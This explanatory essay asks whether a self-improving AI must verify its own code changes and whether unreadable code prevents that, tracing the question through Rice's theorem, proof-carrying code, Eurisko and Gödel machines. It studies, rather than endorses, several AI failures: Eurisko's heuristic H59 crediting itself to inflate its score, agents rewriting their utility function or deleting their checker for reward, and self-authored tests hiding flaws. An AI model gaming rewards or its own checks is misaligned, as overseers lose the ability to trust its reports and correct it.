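# Must a self-improving AI be able to verify its own code changes, and does unreadable code prevent it?

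## What it means for an AI to change itself and check the change

In self-modification, an AI system changes its own code, tools, training or weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine what a neural network does), or builds a new system to replace itself. Any such change can damage the system's abilities or goals. Researchers disagree about who or what has to check the change before it takes effect, and about whether code that nobody can understand makes the check impossible.

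An agent is an AI that picks one action after another in pursuit of a goal. It might have a routine that takes in a description of the situation, scores the available actions and returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose the agent writes a new version that runs in half the time, and proposes to install it. The new version may be faster because it uses a better sorting method, or because it skips actions that rarely score highest, and once a month a skipped action is the one that would have prevented a serious mistake. Because the routine selects all of the agent's later actions, including any later rewrites, a flaw in it can spread to them.

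Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model this situation formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. A policy is a rule that maps everything the agent has done and seen so far to its next action. In their model, each action has two parts. One acts on the world, and the other names the policy the agent will follow from the next step on. An agent that does not modify itself names its current policy every time. Installing the faster routine means naming a different policy.

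The checker is whatever accepts or rejects a proposed change. It may be a person, a test suite, a program that checks proofs, or an AI, possibly the one that wrote the change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, treat it as a function V(p, q) that takes the current program p and the proposed program q and must always stop with an answer, 1 for accept or 0 for reject. They call a checker sound if it accepts only real improvements, so one that rejects everything is sound but useless. They call it complete if it accepts every real improvement.

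Real checkers sometimes accept harmful changes and reject good ones, so *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a checker by the share of harmful changes it accepts and the share of good changes it accepts. Over a long series of changes, any fixed rate of harmful acceptances, however small, is too high because the harmful changes accumulate. A checker that accepts one in a thousand harmful changes will let through about ten of the first ten thousand, and more after that. If the operators tighten the checker, they may push the share of good changes it accepts towards zero, and then the system stops improving.

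### What the agent can change

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a present-day agent as the weights of a large model plus a scaffold, the ordinary program code around the model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and control logic. The paper counts only lasting changes to the agent as self-improvement, so notes that an agent keeps during one task and then discards do not qualify.

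If the routine that selects actions is an ordinary program, it is part of the scaffold, and the agent can edit it as a programmer would and restore the old version if something goes wrong. Changing the weights is slower and more expensive, affects the model's behaviour broadly, and produces numbers that people cannot read as they read a program. The agent might also rewrite the training procedure, which is the code and data that produce the weights, to use other examples or a different reward. Such an edit can be a few readable lines, but its effect appears only in the weights that training produces.

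The agent may also build a separate system and hand its work over. The word "successor" covers the system that exists after any self-modification, whether it is a changed copy or a new design. A single word is useful because, as Yampolskiy (2015) points out in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, a program that keeps improving itself may end up replacing most of its source code, and it is then hard to say what "self" refers to. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise treats both cases as robust delegation, in which an agent makes something more intelligent than itself and needs it to keep serving the original goals.

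These forms overlap. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) discusses SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data, so text produced in the scaffold permanently changes the weights. Someone who inspected only the scaffold's code would miss this change. Writers also disagree about what counts as self-modification. For Everitt and colleagues, an agent that follows a fixed learning rule does not modify its policy, even though its behaviour changes as it learns, because the rule covered the learning from the start. Ren and colleagues do count weight updates that result from the agent's own activity. The wider definition suits the problem of checking better, since new weights can change an agent's goals just as edited code can.

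### What a specification has to say

Verification means establishing that a change has a stated property. The specification is the exact statement of what the program must do or must never do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* distinguishes the specification from the intention behind it. For example, a customer's intention might be to have a phone that filters out annoying calls. The specification requires the program to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every set number of days and block any caller on it. A program can meet this specification and still let through a call centre that changed its number yesterday.

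"Runs faster" is easy to specify. The new routine must take less time on average than the old one on this machine, over these ten thousand recorded situations. "Chooses as before" is also easy to specify but harder to prove, because the new routine must return the same action as the old one in every possible situation. Compilers, the programs that translate code into the machine's own language, have a specification of this kind. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves as the original did. *Safe Recursive Self Improvement with Verified Compilers* (Chlipala, 2026) proposes compilers as a test case for that reason. Some compilers can translate themselves, and a proof of correctness for the first version then carries over to each faster copy, for any number of rounds.

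An agent could require every rewrite of its action-selecting routine to leave its choices unchanged. This would keep its goals safe, but its choices would never improve. If a rewrite is meant to improve them, the specification has to distinguish welcome changes in behaviour from unwelcome ones. Goal stability means that the AI's goals stay the same through its self-modifications, but a specification that only says "keeps my goals" doesn't define which changes in behaviour are acceptable.

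Part of the difficulty is that an agent's behaviour does not reveal its goal. Everitt and colleagues note that for any policy, one can define a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) that gives the highest score when the latest action is the one the policy would choose, and zero otherwise. Every policy is therefore optimal for some goal. If the rewritten agent acts differently, it may be pursuing the old goal more cleverly or pursuing a new one, and its actions fit both explanations.

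The result of the check also depends on which goal the AI uses to judge the change. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers that the interface also accepts a command to replace its utility function with the constant 1. This change is a complete success under the new function, although the agent has given up the chess that the old function rewarded. In their analysis, the ability to self-modify is harmless exactly when the agent foresees a modification's consequences and judges them by its current utility function. That requires a written utility function, but most requirements exist only in ordinary language, which Chlipala elsewhere calls inherently ambiguous. Even "is better overall" needs a more precise definition than it seems to. Yampolskiy asks how one would compare two programs when one plays better chess and the other better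 poker.

### Reading, testing and proof

There are three ways to verify a change, and they fail in different places.

A human or machine reader can go through the new code and reason about what it will do. Unlike the other methods, reading may reveal a danger that the specification omits. Somebody reading the faster routine might spot the line that skips unlikely actions and ask why it is there. But readers tire and overlook things, and the program that runs can differ from the source code they read. Chlipala recalls Ken Thompson's demonstration of this difference. A doctored compiler inserts a hidden entrance into a chosen program, and inserts the code for this trick into every new copy of itself. Once the culprit deletes the trick from the compiler's source code, no source file contains evidence of it.

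Testing means running the program and comparing what it does with the specification. Testers don't need to understand the code, and they examine the program that will actually run. But they can try only some of the inputs for a limited time. Testing can therefore reveal faults but never show that there are none, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in a dictum that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites. Testers can get a statistical guarantee, which is a bound on the chance of failure. For example, if the old and new routines disagreed more often than once in a thousand situations, they would agree on all of 3,000 situations drawn at random less than 5 per cent of the time. Agreement on all 3,000 is decent evidence that they disagree no more often than once in a thousand. But a routine that makes a million selections a day could pass this test and still go wrong nearly a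 thousand times a day, and the bound holds only for situations like the ones the testers drew.

A proof covers every case at once. The prover describes the program in a formal language and derives the specification from that description by strict rules of inference. In a machine-checked proof, a small program has confirmed every step. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, can rewrite its own code only if it has such a proof. No proof can establish that the specification requires the right behavior. Chlipala gives the example of a mail server that always returns the right messages, as specified, but whose response time reveals something about another user's inbox. The proof still succeeds because the specification doesn't cover response time.

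Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, observes that a formal proof can be trusted only as much as whatever checked it, and that this checker needs checking too. In practice, the checking usually stops at a program small enough for many people to have examined.

### Unreadable to whom

Code is unreadable only relative to a reader, and the word covers three situations that have little to do with one another.

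Code may be unreadable to people because it is too long, too strange in style, or deliberately scrambled. Yampolskiy mentions computer viruses that rewrite their own text to escape detection while the underlying algorithm stays the same. People can still test code scrambled in this way, and they may also be able to verify it if its author supplies a proof along with the code.

Code may also be unreadable to the AI that wrote it. An AI can arrive at a program by trying many variants and keeping the one that scores best, and then it knows that the program works without knowing why. A deeper worry is that a system may need disproportionately more intelligence to understand itself as it grows more complex, so a system that begins with a full grasp of its own workings could lose it by improving. Yampolskiy calls this the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have lifted himself by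 his own hair. A separate difficulty is that a system may lack access to its own workings. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that complete self-modification requires a system to recover an adequate description of its own relevant structure, and they find no evidence that current language models can do so.

In the remaining case, no general method can decide whether the new code is an improvement, as Moser and colleagues show with a short construction. Suppose the goal is to print 1 and the current program p prints 0. A candidate q runs the checker on the pair (p, q), then prints 0 if the checker accepts q and 1 if the checker rejects it. (A standard theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.) If the checker accepts q, then q prints 0 and is no improvement, so the checker is unsound. If it rejects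 q, then q prints 1 and was an improvement, so the checker is incomplete. Therefore, no checker that always stops can be both sound and complete for every possible program. Moser and colleagues show that this remains true even if the checker can flip coins and has a chance of error of at most one in three.

Apart from its copy of the checker, q is a few lines long and any programmer could follow it, so its "unreadability" does not come from obscure code. Anyone other than the checker can find out what q does by running it, since it always stops. The result rules out a single method that is right about all programs, but it does not make any particular program uncheckable. A checker can also stay sound by rejecting whenever it is unsure, though it will then miss some improvements. Or it can judge candidates only by what they do within a fixed number of steps. If the list of candidates is finite,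 it can then run them all and find an improvement if there is one. But "improvement" now means a higher score within those steps, and Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which that score rises every time while the true score falls.

### Questions that disputants run together

Arguments about self-modifying AI often slide between three questions.

In the case of the faster routine, the AI apparently doesn't have to check the change itself. Engineers could run the old and new versions side by side and decide without consulting the AI. Whether the AI must do the checking is a harder question when changes come too fast for people to review, or when no outsider can judge them.

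Whether unreadable code prevents the check depends on the reader and the method. If no person can follow the code, people can't check it by reading it, but the AI may still be able to, and a test suite or proof checker may work as well as before.

Definitions cannot settle whether an AI's ability to check code keeps pace with its ability to write it, because that depends on how the two skills grow. An AI might be able to verify every program it can write today, but not every program it can write after its next improvement. Its ability to check might equally grow faster than its ability to write.

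Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Evidence that a more capable AI reads code better bears on the pace of checking and on whether strange code is an obstacle for that AI, but not on whether the AI has to do the checking itself. Likewise, a proof that no general method can judge all programs does not settle whether the programs an AI actually writes are hard for it to judge.

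### The AI's confidence and people's confidence

Suppose the agent checks its faster routine and correctly accepts it. The engineers see only the word "accept", which they would also see if the agent were mistaken, were deceiving them, or had checked the routine against a goal other than theirs. So an AI may have excellent grounds for confidence in a change without people having good grounds to trust the AI.

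Having the agent verify its own checks does not close the gap. Yampolskiy warns that a program that verifies itself may contain the very error that makes it declare itself correct. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) calls this the verifier-deployment gap, the difference between an agent's results on its own checks and its results on an evaluation it cannot see. One cause is a mistake shared by the code and its tests. If an agent wrongly believes that the skipped actions never matter, it will write tests in which they never matter, and its new routine will pass every test.

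People can sometimes check a change for themselves without understanding the code. They can run tests that the agent has never seen. They can also require a machine-checked proof and run the proof checker themselves. They then have to trust the specification and the checker, which is a small program, but they hardly need to trust the agent. This would work well for "chooses as before", but for "keeps my goals" they would first have to write the specification.

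## 1953 to 1997: how programs nobody can read came to be checked

Moser and colleagues' short program, which runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite, belongs to a line of results much older than self-modifying agents. The broadest is a theorem that Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. Rice described a program by the set of numbers it can output, and showed that no general method can tell from a program's code whether that set has a given property, unless the property holds for every program or for none.

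Rice's theorem covers properties of a program's output, such as "outputs the number 7 at some point" or "never outputs a number above 1,000". It does not cover "is under a hundred lines long", because that describes the program's text, and two programs with the same output can differ in length.

The usual modern proof relies on a result from the 1930s. Alan Turing showed that no general method can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker D could decide property P. Assume that a program that runs forever without any output lacks P. (If it has P, the same argument works with the opposite property, which D decides equally well.) Pick any program s that has P. For any program m and input x, write a new program q that runs m on x, discards the result, and then does whatever s does. If m stops on x, q outputs exactly what s outputs,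 so q has P. If m never stops, q never outputs anything, so q lacks P. Running D on q would therefore show whether m stops on x. Turing proved that no method can do this for every m and x, so D cannot exist.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem, like Moser and colleagues' result, rules out only a method that works for every program. People may still be able to establish what a particular program does, and Rice himself remarked that there would of course be "special methods for particular functions".

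Many useful classes of program are decidable, which means that one method can correctly answer a given question about every program in the class. If a program has no loops and takes two small numbers as input, a checker can run it on every possible pair and look at the results. The class has to be narrow, though, and Rice showed that admitting only programs that always stop is not enough. For example, a program can accept a number n, run another program for n steps, and output 1 if the other program has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. This program always stops, but to know whether it ever outputs 1, a checker would have to know whether the other program ever stops, and there are infinitely many values of n to try.

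An author who wants a program approved can deliberately choose a class of programs for which the check is decidable. Rice's theorem applies to checkers that must judge any program they are given, and few checkers have to do that. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) required every jump in certain small programs to go forwards. No instruction could then run twice, so every run had to end, and anyone could confirm this by looking at the jumps. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, later brought similar decidable special cases into the debate over self-modifying AI.

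### Code that a search found

Programs in a decidable class can still look like nonsense. Massalin's 1987 paper *Superoptimizer* described a program that finds the shortest way to compute a function by trying every sequence of machine instructions, from shortest to longest. One test case was the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A standard compiler produced nine instructions for it. Massalin estimated that most programmers would need eight, using comparisons and jumps, and that clever ones could do it in six. The search found a version with four instructions and no comparisons or jumps.

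The four instructions depend on the carry flag, a single bit in which the processor records what spilled over from the last addition or subtraction:

1. Add x to itself. This pushes the sign of x into the carry flag.
2. Subtract a second register, and the carry, from that same register. Whatever the register held before, it now holds −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the doubled x. This sets the carry flag unless x was zero.
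4. Double the second register and add the carry. A negative x gives −2 + 1 = −1, zero gives 0 + 0 = 0, and a positive x gives 0 + 1 = 1.

Massalin could explain the code, but only after the search had found it. Nobody had to understand the trick beforehand, and the search produced no explanation of it.

The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer checked a candidate by turning both it and the original program into logical formulas over the bits of their input. If the formulas matched, the programs agreed on every input. This method was conclusive but slow, checking about 40 programs a second and reaching programs of only three instructions in reasonable time. Massalin then added a quick test before this comparison. For signum, the superoptimizer ran each candidate on −1000, 0 and 456, which eliminated most of them, and then ran the rest on every number from −1024 to 1024. At 50,000 programs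 a second, it could now find programs of a dozen instructions in several hours. Massalin stopped using the formulas, inspected the few programs that passed by hand, and had yet to find a wrong one.

That is a good record, but about two thousand trial inputs are a tiny fraction of the four billion values that a 32-bit register can hold. A later superoptimizer from GNU, the free-software project, has a very small probability of error, according to its documentation, so users have to check each sequence themselves. Others have since restored the conclusive check. STOKE, the subject of *Stochastic program optimization* (2017), searches at random for faster versions of loop-free code. It then translates the old and new versions into formulas about binary numbers and gives them to an automatic solver, which determines whether the two are equivalent. The search can be random because the solver's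 check does not depend on how the code was produced.

### A circuit that used its surroundings

In 1996, search produced something much harder to check. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* reported an experiment on a chip made of logic cells that software can reconfigure and rewire. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at one voltage for the first and another for the second. It had no clock for timing the tones. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while each cycle of the tones lasts about a hundred thousand times longer, so many people thought the task impossible with the hundred cells available.

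Thompson began with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it the two tones, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for each tone. The computer then bred the next 50 from the better scorers, with random changes. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones without any visible fault.

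To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson traced every connection that could lead to the output, which left only about half of the cells. He then held cells at constant values, one after another, to see which made a difference, and narrowed the working core to 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. Its behaviour broke down badly when he fixed the output of one cell, although that output led nowhere. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not settle on a mechanism.

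The circuit also depended on conditions that nobody had written down. It worked perfectly across the range of about ten degrees that the laboratory had reached during the experiment. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output began to flicker. When he loaded the best configuration onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another hundred generations there restored perfect performance.

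An engineer reading the wiring diagram would have wrongly concluded that certain cells did nothing, and removed them. Thompson observed that the gates were not doing logic. The search had used whatever voltages the transistors happened to produce, so a proof that treated the cells as logic gates would have described a different device. Tests on the real chip correctly showed whether the circuit worked, but only at the temperatures and on the patch of silicon tested. The same caution applies to an agent's faster routine if the agent found it by trying variants and keeping the best scorer, because the winning variant may depend on anything that stayed constant during the trials.

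*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* counts it as a key advantage that evolved circuits can exploit regularities in their environment that the experimenter did not have to specify. Thompson wanted to keep this advantage and reduce the risk. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, which would in effect add the missing conditions to the specification. He did not promise success, because no one could test the circuits under every combination of conditions.

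### Source code and the program that runs

Ordinary software depends much less on temperature, but it does depend on the tools that turn its text into something a processor can execute. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson used the doctored compiler that Chlipala recalls to argue that readable source code does not guarantee what runs, because another program always stands between the two. In a passage reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), he extended the warning to assemblers, loaders and the microcode inside the processor, adding that tampering is harder to detect at lower levels. He suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software.

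A later reply, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009), goes beyond trust in people by using a second compiler to test the first. Suppose somebody has a suspect compiler as an executable file, along with its supposed source code. They compile that source with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although its bits will differ because another compiler produced it. They then use this result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler was built by compiling that source with itself, and the translation was honest, the new file should match the suspect file bit for bit. A hidden trick would show up as a mismatch, unless the unrelated compiler contained the same trick.

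Nobody has to read either file to compare them. The comparison assures anyone who reads the source code that it matches the program that runs, but it does not show that the source code is harmless.

### Code that carries its proof

George Necula and Peter Lee had by then found a way to check a program without its source code. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how a computer can verify that machine code from an untrusted source is safe to run. The motivating case was the kernel, the central part of an operating system. A user's program runs fastest there, but a faulty one can damage everything else on the machine.

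The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations a visiting program may carry out and the facts it can rely on when it starts. In Necula and Lee's example, the kernel keeps a table in which each user has an entry consisting of a tag and a data word. A visiting program may read both words of its own entry, but may change the data word only if the tag is not zero. It may not access anything else in the table.

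The programmer then applies a published procedure that works through the machine code from the last instruction to the first and produces a single logical statement. Each instruction that reads or writes memory adds the condition that the policy allows that access. For the table example, the statement amounts to the claim that in every state in which the kernel might start the program, both words are readable, and if the tag is not zero, the data word is writable. If the statement is true, the program can never break the policy.

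Next, the author has to prove the statement. The kernel accepts a proof made by any method, so the author may use an automatic prover, work by hand or combine the two. The author then attaches the finished proof to the code.

Finally, the kernel derives the statement afresh from the code it has received and checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by a published rule. Because the kernel derives the statement itself, a proof that passes must be about this code. If someone alters the program on the way, its statement will normally change and the old proof will no longer fit. If the proof still fits, the altered program is safe as well. Once the proof has passed, the program can run any number of times without further checks.

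The kernel needs no information about the program's purpose or the reasons for its design. Necula and Lee deliberately wrote their example program in an awkward style. It adds one to the data word before checking the tag, and it reuses the register that held the table address. The proof took 1.4 milliseconds to check. The proof checker was about five pages of C code, so a programmer who distrusted it could write another.

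They also tried the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which incoming network messages to pass to an application. They wrote four by hand in machine instructions and simplified the arithmetic until it was hard to recognise. For example, a filter locates one field in a message by shifting a 64-bit number right by 46 places, keeping four of the resulting bits and adding 16. These filters ran about ten times faster than equivalents in the standard system, which interpreted each filter and checked its memory accesses as it ran.

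A prover that Necula and Lee called a toy, and that sometimes needed help, took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof for a filter. Checking one took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Finding a proof takes longer because the prover has to choose among many possible steps, most of which don't lead to a proof. If the program contains a loop, someone also has to come up with an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop and is strong enough to support the rest of the proof. The checker receives all these choices with the proof and only has to confirm that each step obeys its rule.

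This division of labour also gets round Rice's theorem. The kernel only checks whether a given text is a valid proof, which is a decidable question. The program's author has to find the proof, and no procedure can do that for every safe program, but the author can change the program to make it easier to prove safe. If a memory access is hard to prove safe, for example, the author can insert an explicit test before it, which slows the program slightly but makes the proof easy.

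Necula doubted that programmers could prove programs of realistic size in this way. He had more hope for compilers that would produce a proof alongside the code they translate, and AI systems have since begun to write proofs as well. Better provers would not remove the limit that Chlipala's mail server illustrates. The policy for packet filters did not restrict a filter's answer, so a filter that rejected every message would have passed. Even the safety guarantee applies only to a simplified description of the processor, which omits its timing and its caches of recently used data. Necula and Lee omitted these details because a complete description would have been too complex to trust and the details didn't matter for memory safety. If they had mattered, as unmentioned physical details did in the evolved circuit, the proof would not have revealed it.

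### An average that looks wrong

Necula and Lee had to account for the way machine arithmetic wraps round. A register has a fixed number of bits, so a sum too large for it loses its top bit. A small example shows that this can matter a great deal, and that readability has little to do with correctness.

Suppose that a program has to average two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and 255, on a machine that keeps only eight bits of every result. The specification is the exact average, rounded down to a whole number. The readable version adds the numbers and halves the sum. An agent that rewrites its own code might propose this instead:

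(a AND b) + ((a XOR b) shifted right by 1)

AND compares the two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever both have a 1. XOR gives 1 wherever exactly one of them does. A shift to the right by 1 drops the last bit, which halves a number and rounds it down. For 200 and 100, the calculation goes as follows:

| Step | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| a | 11001000 | 200 |
| b | 01100100 | 100 |
| a AND b | 01000000 | 64 |
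| a XOR b | 10101100 | 172 |
| a XOR b, shifted right by 1 | 01010110 | 86 |
| 64 + 86 | 10010110 | 150 |

The result, 150, is correct, while the readable version gets 22. The sum of 200 and 100 is 300, which needs nine bits, so the machine keeps 300 − 256 = 44 and halves that. This happens whenever the two numbers add up to 256 or more, as they do for 32,640 of the 65,536 possible pairs. Tests that used only numbers below 128 would never reveal the error.

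To prove the opaque version correct, start with a single binary place. If both numbers have a 1 there, the two bits add up to 2, AND gives 1 and XOR gives 0. If only one number has a 1, the bits add up to 1, AND gives 0 and XOR gives 1. If neither does, everything is 0. In each case, the sum of the bits equals twice the AND bit plus the XOR bit. Multiply by the value of each place, add up all the places, and the same holds for the whole numbers:

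a + b = 2(a AND b) + (a XOR b)

For 200 and 100, this gives 300 = 128 + 172. Halving both sides turns the first term on the right into a AND b, which is a whole number, so only the second term may need rounding, and the shift rounds it down as the specification requires. The formula therefore gives the exact average, rounded down. Nothing overflows, because neither part exceeds 255, and their sum is the average of two numbers that don't exceed 255 either.

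A computer can check all 65,536 pairs in a fraction of a second, without relying on the proof, by comparing each result with an average computed in wider registers. For 32-bit numbers, the same check would take more than 580 years at a billion pairs a second, but the proof still works with only the upper limit changed.

A person who could not understand the formula could still run the exhaustive trial, or have a proof checker confirm the argument, and then be justified in installing the new version. Both checks work because "the average, rounded down" specifies exactly one right answer for every pair. When a specification is that exact, unreadable code alone does not prevent a check.

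## 2003 to 2008: proof as the condition for a self-rewrite

Necula and Lee's kernel rejected any program that came without a valid proof. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976, rewrote its own rules without requiring a proof. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 account, describes a program that consisted largely of heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to try generalising any operation that had often succeeded. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same format as the things they were about, so it could apply them to one another, discard the weak ones and write new ones. Each heuristic had a score between 0 and 1,000, called Worth, for how useful it had been.

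Lenat used Eurisko to design fleets within a budget for the space-war game Traveller. The fleets won the American tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Each morning, though, Lenat went through the night's results, deleted the heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded those he "understood and liked". He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the 1981 win.

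Eurisko caught some of its own bad changes. It once loosened a heuristic's first test of relevance by replacing an AND with an OR. The new version passed that test far more often but was truly relevant no more often than before, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote rules against repeating the mistake. Eurisko did worse at changing its control program, which selects the next task. Lenat had stored that program in editable form so that Eurisko could improve it, but he reports that this "has always resulted in bugs", and blames Eurisko's poor grasp of programming.

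One of Eurisko's edits resembles the agent's faster routine. Eurisko ran in Lisp, a programming language with two tests of sameness. EQUAL compares the contents of two lists, while EQ is quicker because it only checks whether they are the same object in memory. Two separate lists with the same contents pass EQUAL but fail EQ. One of Eurisko's heuristics recommended replacing a function with a faster one that could often stand in for it, and Eurisko went through its own code replacing EQUAL with EQ. A few of these replacements were improvements, but most were bugs, because EQ cannot always stand in for EQUAL.

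Lenat attributed such failures to the way the code was structured. When he had divided a function into short, labelled parts, Eurisko could make sensible changes to it almost every time, because each label specified what the part was for, what form its code took and roughly how long it should run. Eurisko could almost never make sensible changes to what Lenat called a "large, opaque lump" of code, which he could read but the program could not.

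Another failure involved a new heuristic, H59, whose Worth score quickly reached 999. Lenat could not see why until he watched it run and found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that H59 did nothing else of use, and that other new heuristics kept triggering themselves in an infinite loop. Lenat found tricks like H59's hard to prevent, since any safeguard would be more code that the heuristics could edit. He finally blocked them from editing a small layer of the code.

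### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber classed Lenat's program as human-assisted and proposed a design that would need no human help. His Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

Schmidhuber had earlier worked on learners that kept a self-modification only if rewards came faster afterwards. He wanted proof instead because a trial shows only what has happened so far. A machine meant to maximise its lifetime rewards would need its whole lifetime to test one behaviour fully, leaving no time to try another. A proof can compare the future with a modification to the future without it before the machine makes the change.

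The machine runs for a lifetime of T time steps, takes in inputs, some of which count as rewards, and produces outputs. Its initial program has two parts. One deals with the outside world, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, however mediocre. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite together with a proof that the rewrite is useful. What counts as useful depends on the utility function, which in the standard version is the expected total of all rewards from the present step t to the end:

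u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Schmidhuber allows any other utility function that someone can write down formally, such as one that scores the worst case instead of the average.

The searcher reasons from axioms, statements that it accepts without proof. The designer has to supply several kinds:

- Hardware axioms describe how each step of the processor changes the machine's memory. For example, the number that marks the current instruction goes up by one unless the program orders a jump.
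- Reward axioms fix the value of certain inputs and the cost of computing and acting. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever the bits 11 arrive at a particular place.
- Environment axioms set out what the designer knows about the outside world, which may be no more than a range of possible probability distributions.
- The ordinary axioms of arithmetic and probability theory let the machine reason about uncertain events.
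- Further axioms give the utility function and the machine's initial memory, including the text of its own program.

The searcher looks for proofs by running small programs called proof techniques. A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what some part of the memory currently contains. These operations can add only valid lines, so the finished proof needs no separate check.

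The searcher assigns each technique a probability P, higher for shorter techniques, and divides its time accordingly. In round i, it runs every technique whose P is at least 1 in 2^i, for up to 2^i × P steps. A technique with a probability of one in eight gets one step in round 3, two steps in round 4 and 128 steps in round 10. If some technique can produce the proof in n steps, the whole search takes time proportional to n/P. The factor 1/P doesn't depend on how hard the problem is, but it can be huge. For a technique of 100 instructions, each a choice between two possibilities, it is 2^100, or more than 10^30.

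The search ends when a proof reaches the target theorem, which for some coming time t₁ has the form:

u(switch to the new program at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)

A rewrite can take effect only after the machine has proved the theorem. The machine then checks that t₁ has not yet passed, waits until t₁, and switches to the new program. If it does not switch, the current program keeps running and searching for other rewrites.

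Such a proof need not calculate either utility. Suppose a rewrite would double the speed of one subroutine in the proof searcher and take only a moment to install. It may be easy to prove that the gain over a long lifetime outweighs the time spent installing it.

No person has to read the new program, just as the kernel's designer didn't have to read Necula and Lee's awkward packet filters. But a Gödel machine writes the code, finds the proof and accepts it by itself. It also has to prove much more. A packet filter's proof only had to show that the program kept to certain parts of the memory, whereas the target theorem concerns all the reward the machine will receive over the rest of its lifetime.

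### Why the machine does not settle for a small improvement

By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, a machine that makes the first rewrite it can prove useful does not miss a large gain by accepting a small one. It must prove that switching is better than not switching, and the value of not switching includes everything the searcher would find later.

Suppose rewrite A would double the machine's speed but delete its proof searcher. If the machine waits until tomorrow, it will find rewrite B, which triples the speed. Waiting is then worth more than switching to A, so the target theorem for A is false, and a machine that reasons correctly from true axioms cannot prove it. If such a machine does prove the theorem for a rewrite, switching is better than waiting for any alternative its searcher would have found.

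The same reasoning covers later rewrites. If a new program would search for proofs carelessly and then ruin itself, that loss lowers the utility of switching to it. One proof must therefore account for every change the rewrite makes possible. Schmidhuber presents this as a main strength of the design, but such proofs are harder to obtain than he suggests because of the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty of proving one's own proof system trustworthy.

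The theorem assumes that the axioms do not contradict one another, but they must also be true for the chosen rewrite to be the best in the real world. For example, if the hardware axioms described Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit as logic gates, a Gödel machine could prove that a rewrite was useful and then ruin the circuit by carrying it out. Schmidhuber accepts that physical hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic machine would prove statements that hold only with a certain probability, but those probabilities would still have to be right.

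A Gödel machine also ignores every useful change that it fails to prove useful. Some of these changes have no proof, because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Others have proofs that are too long to find in time. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". But people often accept changes without proof, as Massalin did with programs that had passed only tests and a read-through.

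A Gödel machine can make some use of trials. It can run a program, record the result as a line in a proof, and then prove that switching has the higher expected utility given that result. This requires axioms that connect the cases it has tried to future ones. An engineer can rely on a hunch about that connection, but the machine can use only what its designer wrote down and what follows from it.

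Even with perfect axioms, the machine improves only by the standard of its utility function. If repeatedly pressing a lever earned the most reward, the machine might delete its proof searcher to press faster. The target theorem for that rewrite would be true, and the machine would no longer check anything afterwards.

Schmidhuber left open which theorems a designer should supply in advance so that a practical machine would not start too slowly. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 is named after his Gödel machine but uses tests instead of proofs to judge changes to its code.

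### Yudkowsky's comparison with computer chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a less technical case for proof in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. He began with chip design, where engineers already used proof. The maker of a chip with 155 million transistors cannot send out a correction after selling it, so it is worth proving the design correct beforehand.

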